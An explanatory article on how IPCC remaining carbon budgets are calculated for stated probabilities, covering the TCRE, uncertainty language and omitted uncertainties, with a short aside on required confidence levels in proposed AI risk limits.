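# Carbon budgets with stated probabilities, and what they show about limits on AI risk that require a confidence level

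## What is a carbon budget, and what does "a 67 percent chance" mean?

A remaining carbon budget is the net amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit from a given date while keeping global warming below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. The best-known budgets come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC first published them in 2013. A typical one, from 2021, allows 400 billion tonnes of CO2 (GtCO2) from the start of 2020 for a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. The world emits about 42 GtCO2 a year, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of the IPCC's main climate figures.

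Warming here means the rise in average surface temperature that people have caused since 1850–1900. The limits of 1.5°C and 2°C come from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. "Net" means the CO2 people put into the air minus the CO2 they deliberately take out.

### Why the total is finite

The warming that CO2 causes is nearly proportional to the total CO2 people have emitted. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* gives a best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Climate scientists call this ratio the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE.

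This proportionality is a little surprising, because the steps between emitting CO2 and warming the surface are not themselves proportional. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less additional heat than the one before, which on its own would make warming level off as emissions accumulate. But the ocean also becomes less able to absorb heat and carbon as total emissions grow, which increases the warming from each tonne. The IPCC's *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*, a chapter of the same 2021 report, attributes the near-constant ratio of warming to emissions to these two effects offsetting each other. It states with high confidence that the ratio holds up to at least 5,500 GtCO2 of cumulative emissions. People emitted about 2,390 GtCO2 between 1850 and 2019, so the temperature limits now under discussion fall well within that range.

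Warming from CO2 depends on the total emitted, so it matters little when a particular tonne is emitted. Methane lasts only about a decade in the atmosphere, so its warming effect depends more on the yearly rate of emission than on the running total. A carbon budget therefore counts only CO2, and the scientists who calculate it allow separately for the warming from other gases.

Because each further tonne of CO2 adds warming, holding temperature at a given level means that only a finite amount can still be emitted and that net emissions must eventually reach zero. The longer cuts are delayed, the faster emissions must then fall. With a budget of 400 GtCO2 and emissions of 40 GtCO2 a year, a straight-line decline to zero could last 20 years. If emissions instead stayed level for five years, half the budget would be gone, and emissions would have to fall to zero in the next ten. Once the budget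 is used up, the world must either accept more warming or remove CO2 from the air on a large scale.

### The 2021 budgets

The table gives the IPCC budgets in GtCO2, counted from the start of 2020 until the world reaches net zero CO2 emissions. The percentages are the chances of staying below the temperature limit.

| Temperature limit | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
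| 1.7°C | 1,450 | 1,050 | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2.0°C | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

The figures for 1.5°C have quickly become outdated. Forster and colleagues estimate the budget for a 50 percent chance at 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2026, a little more than three years of emissions at the current rate.

Along each row, the budget shrinks as the percentage rises. The percentage is an avoidance probability, the chance that warming stays below the limit if the world keeps to the budget. Because nobody knows the exact value of the TCRE, a budget with a higher chance of success has to be small enough to keep warming below the limit even if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate.

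A simplified case makes this concrete. Suppose that CO2 may still cause 0.3°C of warming before the limit is reached. With a TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, that corresponds to 0.3 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000, or about 670 GtCO2. The IPCC treats the uncertainty in the TCRE as a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0.45, so there is an even chance that the true value is higher and that 670 GtCO2 is too much. Anyone who wants better odds must divide by a larger number. If the likely range covers the middle two-thirds of the curve, about five-sixths of the probability lies below 0.63, and 0.3 ÷ 0.63 × 1,000 is about 480 GtCO2. Emissions of 480 GtCO2 would break the limit only if the TCRE were above 0.63, roughly a one-in-six chance. In general:

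budget for probability *p* = 1,000 × (warming still allowed from CO2) ÷ (the TCRE value that has probability *p* of being high enough)

The TCRE is only one of five inputs to the full calculation, but dividing by it already explains why the budgets in the table are unevenly spaced. At 1.5°C, going from a 50 percent chance down to 17 percent adds 400 GtCO2, while going from 50 up to 83 percent removes only 200. The bell curve for the TCRE is symmetrical, but dividing by a value below the middle raises the budget more than dividing by a value equally far above the middle lowers it. In the simplified case, a TCRE of 0.27 gives about 1,110 GtCO2, which is 440 above the middle budget, while a TCRE of 0.63 gives a budget only 190 below it.

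In the table, raising the chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C from 50 to 67 percent shrinks the budget by 100 GtCO2, or about two and a half years of present emissions. For 2°C, the same increase shrinks the budget by 200 GtCO2.

### What the 67 percent is a chance of

Earth's TCRE has one value, though scientists don't know exactly what it is. If the world emits exactly 400 GtCO2 after 2019 and then stops, warming either will or will not stay below 1.5°C. The 67 percent is the probability that scientists, given what they know, assign to it staying below.

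The 67 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C also applies only if emissions stay within the budget, and it does not include a forecast of whether governments will keep to it. The IPCC budgets refer to human-caused warming and exclude natural swings from year to year, so one year above 1.5°C does not by itself mean the budget is exhausted. The percentage mainly covers uncertainty in the TCRE and leaves out several other uncertainties.

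Rogelj (2021), in *A deep dive into the IPCC's updated carbon budget numbers*, gives two ways to understand a policy designed around the 50 percent budget of 500 GtCO2. In the first, there is a one-in-two chance that warming ends up below 1.5°C. In the second, there is a one-in-two chance that governments will have to tighten their policies beyond the original budget over the coming decades to hold warming to 1.5°C. The odds are the same, but in the second, the budget is a plan that governments can revise as they learn how sensitive the climate is, which only helps if they revise it while there are still emissions left to cut.

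### Three parts of one limit

A carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can emit while keeping a required probability, such as 67 percent, of avoiding a given outcome, such as warming above 1.5°C. The IPCC table lists temperature limits in its rows, probabilities in its columns and tonnes of CO2 in its cells. Governments cannot set the global temperature directly, but they can restrict emissions, and climate scientists can estimate the emissions limit that corresponds to a temperature limit.

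A tonnage alone does not identify a goal. The table lists 900 GtCO2 twice, as the budget for a 17 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C and as the budget for an 83 percent chance of staying within 2°C. A government that planned for its share of 900 GtCO2 could truthfully say that the plan had a low chance of meeting the stricter limit or a fairly high chance of meeting the looser one. Someone who hears only "a budget for 1.5°C" does not know what chance of success the speaker has accepted.

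Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on the IPCC's carbon budgets since they first appeared, describes the temperature limit and the likelihood of meeting it as "two normative choices", meaning choices about values. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, a plain-language companion to the 2021 report, Allan, Arias and colleagues add a third choice, how far to cut other greenhouse gases, which can move the budget by 220 GtCO2 or more in either direction. They write that science can inform all three, but that these "ultimately represent subjective choices". Physics can establish that a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C requires a budget 100 GtCO2 smaller than an even chance does, but whether a one-in-three chance of failure is acceptable depends on how bad the failure would be, who would suffer from it and what the extra cuts would cost. The IPCC lists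 budgets for five probabilities and leaves the choice among them to whoever uses the table.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC has two separate vocabularies for uncertainty, and both appear in its statements about carbon budgets. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, defined them for scientists who write the assessments. The likelihood scale ties ordinary words to probabilities:

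| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

"Likely" therefore means a probability of at least 66 percent, though the guidance allows the boundaries to be fuzzy. Keeping to a 67 percent budget only just makes it likely that warming stays below the limit, and keeping to a 50 percent budget makes it about as likely as not. None of the budgets in the 2021 table reaches "very likely", which requires a probability of at least 90 percent. Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to consider stating the probability of both an outcome and its opposite, because people react more strongly to a 10 percent chance of dying than to a 90 percent chance of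 surviving. Following that advice would mean reporting a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C together with the 33 percent chance of exceeding it.

The confidence scale runs from "very low" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "very high", with no numbers attached. It expresses how well founded a finding is, which authors judge by the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and by how far the different lines of evidence and the experts agree. Under the guidance, "Confidence should not be interpreted probabilistically".

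The IPCC uses both scales in consecutive sentences about the TCRE. It has high confidence that warming is nearly proportional to cumulative CO2 emissions, which is a judgement about the strength of the evidence for a relationship. It then gives 0.27°C to 0.63°C per 1,000 GtCO2 as the likely range, which is a probability statement about a number. The evidence for the relationship can be strong even when the range for the number is wide.

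Mixing up the scales can badly distort a finding. The same summary expresses "medium confidence" that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water northwards through the Atlantic, will not collapse abruptly before 2100. "Medium" describes how well supported that claim is, not how probable it is. A reader who took it to mean about 50 percent would wrongly conclude that a collapse this century is as likely as not. The guidance also forbids the reverse error of writing "about as likely as not" when the probability is unknown.

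Mastrandrea and colleagues allow IPCC authors to give a probability without a confidence label when their confidence in the finding is high or very high. A percentage without a label in an IPCC report is therefore supposed to be based on good evidence. Outside the IPCC, there is no such rule, and the same percentage could be based on decades of measurements or on a guess.

That difference matters for AI. Some proposals for governing advanced AI set a risk limit, which is the highest probability of a defined harm that a rule would tolerate over a defined period. Estimates of that probability are very uncertain, and they have no basis comparable to the measured relationship between CO2 and warming. Suppose a rule tolerates a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000. An assessor's best estimate for a new system is 1 in 20,000, but the assessor cannot rule out 1 in 500. The best estimate is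 within the limit, but the pessimistic one exceeds it by a factor of 20. Whether the developer may go ahead depends on the required confidence, meaning how sure the assessor must be that the system meets the limit. Unlike the IPCC's confidence scale, the required confidence could be a percentage. If a rule states only the tolerable risk, someone else has to choose the required confidence.

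## How is a budget for a chosen probability calculated?

Climate scientists calculate a budget by estimating how much more warming CO2 can cause before the temperature reaches the limit, converting that warming into tonnes of CO2 with the TCRE, and subtracting the CO2 that people have emitted since the date of the temperature estimate. They use different values of the TCRE in the same formula to get budgets for different probabilities.

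Rogelj, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets*, set out this method after a run of studies had published very different budgets for nominally the same temperature goals. The studies had used different definitions, models and assumptions about gases other than CO2, and readers could not easily tell which of these explained the gap between two numbers. With the calculation split into separate terms, they can check the terms one by one. The IPCC's 2021 budgets and the yearly updates by Forster and colleagues both use the method. Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets*, write the formula with recent emissions as a term of its own:

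remaining carbon budget = (temperature limit − warming to date − future non-CO2 warming − zero emissions commitment) ÷ TCRE − Earth system feedbacks − CO2 emitted since the reference point

Everything inside the brackets is in degrees, and the result of the subtraction is the warming that CO2 may still cause.

### The terms

The temperature limit and the warming to date must use the same starting period and the same measure of global temperature. Rogelj and colleagues report that switching between common measures alters the estimate of past warming by around 10 percent, which can change the budget by more than 400 GtCO2.

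For the warming to date, scientists count only the warming that people have caused and average it over ten years. Forster and colleagues put it at 1.24°C for 2016–2025. Human-caused warming in 2025 alone was higher, at 1.37°C, because temperatures rose throughout the decade. The 1.24°C represents warming at the middle of the decade, around the start of 2021, which is the formula's reference point. The last term subtracts the CO2 that people have emitted since then.

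Future non-CO2 warming is the net warming from everything people emit other than CO2, counted from the reference decade until CO2 emissions reach net zero. Methane and nitrous oxide warm the planet, while aerosols, such as the sulphate particles from burning coal and oil, cool it. Cleaner energy reduces both, and losing the aerosols reveals warming they had masked. To estimate the net effect, Lamboll and colleagues run a large database of emissions scenarios through two simple climate models. In one of the models, they run each scenario twice, once with all human emissions and once with CO2 alone, and the difference in temperature is the non-CO2 warming. They then fit a curve across the scenarios to estimate the non-CO2 warming for a given temperature limit. It tends to be larger for looser limits. Measured from 2010–2019, it is 0.13°C in scenarios that meet 1.5°C and 0.22°C in scenarios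 that meet 2°C.

In the 2026 budgets, this term assumes that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050, nitrous oxide by about 20 percent and sulphur dioxide by about 80 percent. Forster and colleagues warn that if the cuts in methane and nitrous oxide do not happen, every budget they list is too large.

The TCRE treats warming from emissions as immediate. Temperature might continue to rise, or might fall, after net CO2 emissions stop, and the zero emissions commitment corrects for this. The IPCC's best estimate of the commitment is zero, so it doesn't change the central calculation, but the uncertainty around that estimate is large and the published percentages don't include it.

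Earth system feedbacks are natural responses to warming that the TCRE does not already cover, chiefly the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. The formula counts them as if they were human CO2 emissions. The IPCC estimates that they reduce the budget by 26 GtCO2 for each further degree of warming, though it has low confidence in the exact figure. Warming from 1.24°C to 1.5°C is a further 0.26°C, so the reduction is about 7 GtCO2.

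### The 1.5°C budget from the start of 2026

With the values that Forster and colleagues published in June 2026, the calculation for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C runs as follows:

1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 − 0 = 0.16°C of warming still allowed from CO2

0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 = about 360 GtCO2 from the reference point

360 − 213 already emitted − 7 for feedbacks = about 140 GtCO2

The published budget is 130 GtCO2. Most of the difference comes from rounding. Without rounding the middle step, the calculation gives 136 GtCO2, and a change of 0.003°C in the allowed warming would account for the remaining 6 GtCO2.

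The result is very sensitive to the temperature terms. With a TCRE of 0.45, each hundredth of a degree changes the budget by about 22 GtCO2, or half a year of emissions. Scientists know the warming to date much less precisely than that, with a likely range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C around the estimate of 1.24°C. Careful estimates can therefore differ. The Global Carbon Project, a research network that tracks CO2 emissions, puts the budget for an even chance at 170 GtCO2, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). That is about 30 percent more than 130, but less than 0.02°C of extra allowed warming would account for the difference. For 2°C, the two published figures are 1,055 and 1,050 GtCO2.

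### Where the probability enters

The probability depends on which TCRE value scientists divide by, as in the simplified case with 0.3°C. The calculation above uses the middle value, 0.45, which gives an even chance. For a 67 percent chance, they divide by the 67th percentile, about 0.53°C per 1,000 GtCO2, because the true TCRE has a 67 percent chance of being lower. The IPCC labels the columns in its full table of budgets "Percentiles of TCRE".

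The percentiles can be calculated from the likely range, 0.27 to 0.63, which the IPCC treats as one standard deviation either side of the middle of its bell curve. The standard deviation is therefore 0.18. The table below compares the budgets that Forster and colleagues published for 1.5°C with a reconstruction from rounded inputs. The reconstruction uses these percentiles in the formula, with 0.16°C of allowed warming and 220 GtCO2 to subtract.

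| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | TCRE (°C per 1,000 GtCO2) | Reconstructed budget (GtCO2) | Published budget (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 510 | 480 |
| 17% | 0.28 | 355 | 340 |
| 33% | 0.37 | 210 | 210 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 135 | 130 |
| 67% | 0.53 | 80 | 80 |
| 83% | 0.62 | 35 | 30 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 15 | 10 |

The match is close at probabilities of 33 percent and above. It is looser at lower probabilities, where the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies any error. The distribution of a single physical quantity therefore accounts for nearly all the spread between the columns of the published table.

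Researchers who want to vary several terms at once use random sampling. Lamboll and colleagues draw ten million values each for the TCRE, the zero emissions commitment and the feedbacks, calculate a budget from each set, and sort the results. The budget for a 67 percent chance is the value that 67 percent of the results exceed.

When TCRE is sampled from a bell curve, slightly under 1 percent of the draws are negative, which would mean that CO2 cools the planet. For these draws the formula usually returns a negative budget, which the sorting places among the smallest, even though no amount of CO2 would break the limit in that case. Lamboll and colleagues found that replacing these draws with tiny positive values makes little difference to budgets for chances between 50 and 90 percent, but it matters more at the extremes. Counting the negative draws as they do would lower the reconstructed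 10 percent budget from about 510 to about 490, which may explain part of the gap with the published 480.

Using a bell curve is a judgement, because the evidence has not settled the shape of the distribution. The TCRE could instead follow a lognormal distribution, which cannot go below zero and has a longer tail on the high side. With the same likely range, its middle value would be about 0.41 instead of 0.45, so the budget for an even chance would be larger. The IPCC calculated that this change would raise its 2021 budgets by 12 percent at the 50th percentile and 9 percent at the 67th, but by only 2 percent at the 83rd, where the two curves nearly coincide. For 1.5°C, the increase at the 50th percentile is more than half of the 100 GtCO2 difference between the 50 and 67 percent budgets. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates international climate research, is preparing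 a new assessment of the TCRE for the next IPCC report, so the percentages may soon be based on a different distribution.

### The price of confidence

The table below lists all the budgets from Forster and colleagues, in GtCO2 from the start of 2026. The last column shows how much smaller the budget is for a 67 percent chance than for a 50 percent chance.

| Temperature limit | 10% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% | Cut from 50% to 67% |
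|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 480 | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 38% |
| 1.6°C | 840 | 630 | 430 | 320 | 240 | 170 | 130 | 25% |
| 1.7°C | 1,210 | 930 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 | 22% |
| 1.8°C | 1,570 | 1,220 | 870 | 680 | 550 | 430 | 370 | 19% |
| 1.9°C | 1,940 | 1,510 | 1,090 | 860 | 700 | 560 | 480 | 19% |
| 2.0°C | 2,300 | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 | 18% |

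In the IPCC's 2021 figures, raising the probability of staying within 1.5°C from 50 to 67 percent reduced the carbon budget by a fifth. The same increase now reduces it by well over a third. For 2°C, the reduction was 15 percent in 2021 and is 18 percent now.

Moving from the 50th to the 67th percentile cuts the 1.5°C budget by a larger percentage than the 2°C budget because emissions since the reference point are subtracted after the division. Dividing by 0.53 instead of 0.45 reduces the result by 15 percent, whatever the temperature limit. That result counts from the reference point, around the start of 2021, so the 213 GtCO2 emitted since then must still be subtracted, and this amount is the same at every probability. For 1.5°C, the division gives about 356 GtCO2 at the 50th percentile and 302 at the 67th, a loss of 54. Subtracting 220 from the 50th-percentile figure leaves only 136, so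 the loss is about 39 percent of the remaining budget. For 2°C, the division gives roughly 1,280 GtCO2 at the 50th percentile. The loss is larger in tonnes, at about 190, but smaller as a share of the remaining 1,050.

In general, if *G* is the amount that the division gives at the 50th percentile and *S* is the amount to subtract:

share of the budget lost in going from 50 to 67 percent = 0.15 × *G* ÷ (*G* − *S*)

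When *G* is much larger than *S*, the share stays near 15 percent, but it climbs steeply as *G* shrinks towards *S*. In the 2021 calculation for 1.5°C, *G* was about 720 GtCO2 and *S* about 220, so past emissions and feedbacks accounted for about 30 percent of *G*. *S* has hardly changed since, because each calculation starts from the middle of the latest decade and subtracts about five years of emissions. *G* has halved, partly because of emissions since 2020 and partly because scientists have revised their estimates, so *S* is now more than 60 percent of *G*.

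There is also a physical reason for this. If the TCRE is 0.53 instead of 0.45, the 213 GtCO2 emitted since the reference point have caused 0.11°C of warming instead of 0.10°C. That leaves about 0.05°C for future CO2 instead of 0.06°C, and each future tonne uses up more of it. Both effects shrink the budget, and the effect of past emissions matters more when little allowable warming remains.

Raising the probability of staying within 1.5°C from 50 to 67 percent now reduces the budget by 50 GtCO2, a little over one year of emissions, compared with 100 GtCO2 in 2021. But the reduction is now a larger share of the remaining budget, and this share determines how much faster emissions have to fall. If emissions declined in a straight line from 42 GtCO2 a year, they would have to reach zero in just over six years to stay within the 50 percent budget of 130 GtCO2, and in just under four years to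 stay within the 67 percent budget of 80 GtCO2. For 2°C, the same increase in probability would shorten the decline from about 50 years to about 41.

Raising the probability from 50 to 83 percent removes more than three-quarters of the 1.5°C budget, compared with about a third of the 2°C budget. At a 90 percent chance, the minimum for the IPCC's "very likely", the 1.5°C budget is 10 GtCO2, which the world emits in about three months. In the reconstruction, this budget reaches zero at a probability of around 94 percent. At 95 percent it is slightly negative, so even the fastest emissions cuts would not be enough, and people would have to take more CO2 out of the air than they put in, starting from 2026.

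The 1.5°C row also shows how delay lowers the chance of staying below 1.5°C. If CO2 emissions continued at 42 GtCO2 a year and then stopped abruptly, with the assumed cuts in other gases still taking place, the chance would be roughly 67 percent if CO2 emissions stopped at the end of 2027, 50 percent at the end of 2028, 33 percent at the end of 2030 and 17 percent at the end of 2033.

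## What does the percentage leave out?

The five percentages in the IPCC's 2021 summary table cover less than their heading, "Likelihood of limiting global warming to temperature limit", suggests. According to a footnote, they reflect uncertainty in the TCRE and in Earth system feedbacks, and the feedbacks matter little at 1.5°C. Forster and colleagues label the percentages in their own table more explicitly, as "TCRE uncertainty only". A 67 percent budget therefore has a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below the limit if every other number in the calculation is right.

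### What the IPCC lists separately

In the notes to its table, the IPCC gives rough sizes for the other uncertainties. The warming equivalents below use the central TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the budget (GtCO2) | Equivalent warming | Does the percentage cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming to date | ±550 | 0.25°C | Partly |
| Climate response to non-CO2 emissions | ±220 | 0.10°C | Partly |
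| Zero emissions commitment | ±420 | 0.19°C | No |
| CO2 emissions since 2015 | ±20 | 0.01°C | No |
| Size of future cuts in non-CO2 emissions | ±220 or more | 0.10°C or more | No |

The uncertainty in past warming alone is larger than the 500 GtCO2 that the IPCC allowed in 2021 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C.

The percentage already covers some of the uncertainty about past warming, because scientists estimate the TCRE partly from that warming. They divide the warming that CO2 has caused by the CO2 that people have emitted. If past warming was greater than they think, the TCRE is probably greater too, and its range already allows for some of that error. Similarly, if aerosols have masked more warming than the best estimate assumes, CO2 must have caused more, so the TCRE must be higher too. Adding the full ±550 and ±220 GtCO2 to the existing spread would count some of the same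 errors twice.

Lamboll and colleagues give another reason for leaving past warming out. The IPCC considers pre-industrial temperatures known only to within about 0.2°C. But researchers who study the effects of 1.5°C of warming use the same baseline as those who calculate the budgets, so an error in the baseline changes what "1.5°C" refers to without changing how much harm a given amount of CO2 will do. Lamboll and colleagues call this a definitional uncertainty. However, much of the uncertainty about past warming is about how much of it people caused, which an agreed baseline would not settle. Forster and colleagues put observed warming for 2016–2025 between 1.13°C and 1.36°C, but human-caused warming between 1.0°C and 1.5°C.

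The zero emissions commitment, which is the further warming or cooling after emissions stop, is a clearer omission. Lamboll and colleagues represent it as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.19°C. When they remove this uncertainty from their calculation, the 1.5°C budget grows by only 4 GtCO2 for a 50 percent chance, but by 102 GtCO2 for a 66 percent chance and 327 GtCO2 for a 90 percent chance. The effect grows because a budget with a higher chance of success has to allow for more possible warming after emissions stop.

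Even the symmetrical curve may overstate the budget, because any cooling after net zero could come too late to keep peak warming below the limit. When Lamboll and colleagues counted only the cases in which warming continues after net zero, the budget for a 50 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C fell by 123 GtCO2, or 39 percent, the largest effect of any change they tried. They treat this reduction as an upper bound, because models suggest that some of the cooling comes before net zero when emissions decline gradually.

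### Methane cuts are a choice

Non-CO2 warming depends on how much methane and aerosols people emit and on how strongly the climate responds to a given quantity of each. The response is a matter of physics, and Lamboll and colleagues estimate that uncertainty about it amounts to about 120 GtCO2 for the 1.5°C budget and 210 GtCO2 for the 2°C budget.

Future emissions depend on farming, diets, gas leaks and air pollution rules. Forster and colleagues estimate that the budgets could move by about 200 GtCO2 either way, depending on how successful cuts are. That is more than the 130 GtCO2 left for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Lamboll and colleagues recalculated the 1.5°C budget with scenarios from one economic model and one storyline about population, urbanisation and education at a time, and the results ranged from 80 to 490 GtCO2 depending on the assumptions.

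To include uncertainty about future methane emissions in the percentage, scientists would need a probability for each possible level. They have a large database of scenarios, but the share with deep methane cuts depends on which modelling teams contributed and which targets they set. For this reason, the guidelines for an earlier IPCC database tell users not to treat its scenarios as a statistical distribution.

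Better data would not remove the problem, because the governments that use carbon budgets also decide how far to cut methane. A probability that already includes a guess about a government's methane policy can't help that government choose one. The IPCC avoids this for CO2 by making the 67 percent conditional on people keeping to the budget. Treating methane as a second condition is consistent with that, but the presentation is weak because the CO2 condition is the number in the table, while the assumed cut in methane is in the accompanying text. Lamboll and colleagues suggest that a more precise budget would have to be tied to a particular path for non-CO2 emissions. A table could, for example, list one 67 percent budget for a world that halves methane emissions and another for a world that does not.

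### "66 percent" has meant different things

The IPCC has not always meant the same thing by these percentages. *Differences between carbon budget estimates unravelled* (Rogelj, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2016) compared the budgets from different parts of the IPCC's 2013–2014 assessment. The table shows three of them for 2°C, in GtCO2 counted from 2015.

| What "66 percent" referred to | Includes gases other than CO2? | Budget |
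|---|---|---|
| Probability from the IPCC's assessed range for the TCRE | No | 1,620 |
| Share of model runs that stayed below 2°C | Yes | 850 |
| Minimum probability of staying below 2°C, across a set of scenarios | Yes | 590 to 1,240 |

The 2014 Synthesis Report, the IPCC's summary of that whole assessment, contained both budgets that include other gases. Scientists calculated the 850 GtCO2 budget from runs of many climate models under one scenario with very high emissions. They added up the CO2 emitted by the time a third of the runs had passed 2°C. The "66 percent" referred to the two-thirds of runs that were still below that limit.

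A share of models is not a probability, because modelling centres contributed whatever runs they had and nobody selected the models to represent the full range of ways the real climate might behave. The IPCC cautioned in the caption to *TFE.8, Figure 1*, a 2013 chart of warming against cumulative emissions, that the ranges across models "do not represent a formal uncertainty assessment". Rogelj and colleagues rank such a collection as the least robust basis for an uncertainty range. They rank a careful statistical sample of one model's settings above it, and an expert assessment of several lines of evidence highest.

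The meaning of the percentage also affected how much the budget seemed to shrink as the required confidence rose. When the percentage was a share of models, raising it from 50 to 66 percent reduced the 2°C budget from 960 to 850 GtCO2, or by 11 percent. When it was based on the assessed range for the TCRE, the same increase reduced the CO2-only budget from 2,390 to 1,620 GtCO2, or by 32 percent.

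The 66 percent probability attached to the range of 590 to 1,240 GtCO2 was a minimum. The IPCC had selected every scenario with a probability between 66 and 100 percent of staying below 2°C, and Rogelj and colleagues found that their average probability was about 75 percent. The range shows how the budgets varied between scenarios, so its lower end does not have a higher stated probability than its upper end.

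Rogelj and colleagues also explained why the totals differed so much. Allowing for other gases across many scenarios removed about 420 GtCO2 from the CO2-only budget. Replacing scenarios that cross 2°C with scenarios that stay below it removed another 260 to 310 GtCO2. Between a third and a half of that second reduction came from the higher average probability of staying below 2°C. At least another third came from timing, since CO2 takes about a decade to have its full warming effect. If emissions are still high when a scenario crosses 2°C, the most recent emissions have not yet caused all their warming, so the budget comes out too large.

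The budget with the soundest probability was the least useful in practice, because it assumed that only CO2 affects the climate. The IPCC had given 1,620 GtCO2 a 66 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C, but if people emitted that much, warming would stay below 2°C in fewer than a third of the models once other gases were included. Rogelj and colleagues recommended 590 to 1,240 GtCO2 for policy instead, and they asked the IPCC to make its methods more consistent and traceable.

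Since 2018, the IPCC has taken its percentages from the assessed distribution of the TCRE, using a central estimate for non-CO2 warming. This is a sounder basis than a count of models, but it also means the "66 percent" of 2014 and the "67 percent" of 2021 measure different things.

### Two attempts to combine the uncertainties

In 2021, a group of climate scientists published a budget whose percentages cover most of the physical uncertainties at once. They estimated the TCRE from observations:

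TCRE = warming to date × (1 − non-CO2 share) ÷ CO2 emitted to date

The non-CO2 share is the fraction of the total human influence on Earth's energy balance that comes from agents other than CO2. With 1.18°C of human-caused warming in 2019, a share of 0.14 and 2,350 GtCO2 emitted, the formula gives about 0.43°C per 1,000 GtCO2, close to their published middle value of 0.44. They then calculated the total budget, counted from pre-industrial times:

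total budget = CO2 emitted to date × (temperature limit − zero emissions commitment) ÷ warming to date × (1 − future non-CO2 share) ÷ (1 − present non-CO2 share)

Subtracting the CO2 already emitted leaves the remaining budget. The group repeated the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each draw uses one value for past warming throughout, which avoids the double counting that would come from adding the IPCC's separate ranges together. A draw with high past warming has both a higher TCRE and less warming left before the limit. The group also paired high present values of the non-CO2 share with high future ones.

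They found that a budget of 440 GtCO2 from the start of 2020 would give a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, 230 a 67 percent chance and 670 a 33 percent chance. The IPCC's figures for the same start date are 500, 400 and 650. The budgets for a 33 percent chance are nearly the same, but the group's budget for a 67 percent chance is little more than half the IPCC's. Raising the probability from 50 to 67 percent reduces the budget by 210 GtCO2 in their calculation and by 100 in the IPCC's. They also found a 17 percent chance that the budget was already below zero in 2020, in which case warming would have passed 1.5°C even without further emissions.

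The extra spread comes from inputs other than the TCRE, and no single one dominates. The group's 90 percent range for the TCRE, 0.32°C to 0.62°C, is narrower than the range to which the IPCC assigns only about a two-thirds probability. Removing the uncertainty in the present non-CO2 share raises the 67 percent budget from 230 to 260 GtCO2. Removing it for past warming gives 290 GtCO2, and removing it for the zero emissions commitment gives 300 GtCO2.

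The group deliberately left future policy on other gases out of the distribution because they considered human decisions unsuited to a formal probability. They reported the effect of that policy separately, as a shift of 170 GtCO2 in either direction, so the budget for an even chance could be 270 or 610 GtCO2 depending on those decisions.

Lamboll and colleagues combined the uncertainties differently. Their random draws did not include past warming. For limiting warming to 1.5°C, they obtained a central budget of about 250 GtCO2 as of January 2023, with budgets of −170 GtCO2 for an 83 percent chance and 840 GtCO2 for a 17 percent chance. They estimated the uncertainty in the response to non-CO2 emissions separately, at 160 to 280 GtCO2. To combine the two, they fitted a skewed curve to each set of results, drew a million values from each curve and summed them. The combined range was −200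 to 830 GtCO2.

The non-CO2 response changed the range very little, because independent errors partly cancel and the largest one dominates the total. The combined range is still 1,030 GtCO2 wide, compared with 600 between the IPCC's 17 and 83 percent budgets in 2021, even though Lamboll and colleagues' central budget is half the size. Since their 83 percent budget is well below zero, the chance that the world had already used up the 1.5°C budget must be greater than 17 percent.

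For 2°C, their combined range is 600 to 2,240 GtCO2, with a central estimate of 1,220. The range is also wide, but the 83 percent budget is well above zero.

### How far a stated probability can be off

A simple calculation with the 2026 figures shows how much an omitted uncertainty can matter. It takes the 0.16°C of warming that CO2 may still cause before the 1.5°C limit and adds an independent error with a modest standard deviation of 0.1°C, about half the value Lamboll and colleagues use for the zero emissions commitment alone.

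Forster and colleagues give a budget of 80 GtCO2 a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below the limit. Adding back the 220 GtCO2 that the formula subtracts for recent emissions and feedbacks gives 300 GtCO2, which would cause 0.135°C of warming at the central TCRE and leave a margin of 0.025°C. The standard deviation of the TCRE is 0.18°C per 1,000 GtCO2, so the uncertainty in the warming from 300 GtCO2 is 0.054°C. The margin is 0.46 times that uncertainty, which on a bell curve corresponds to a 68 percent chance of staying below the limit, matching the stated 67 percent apart from rounding.

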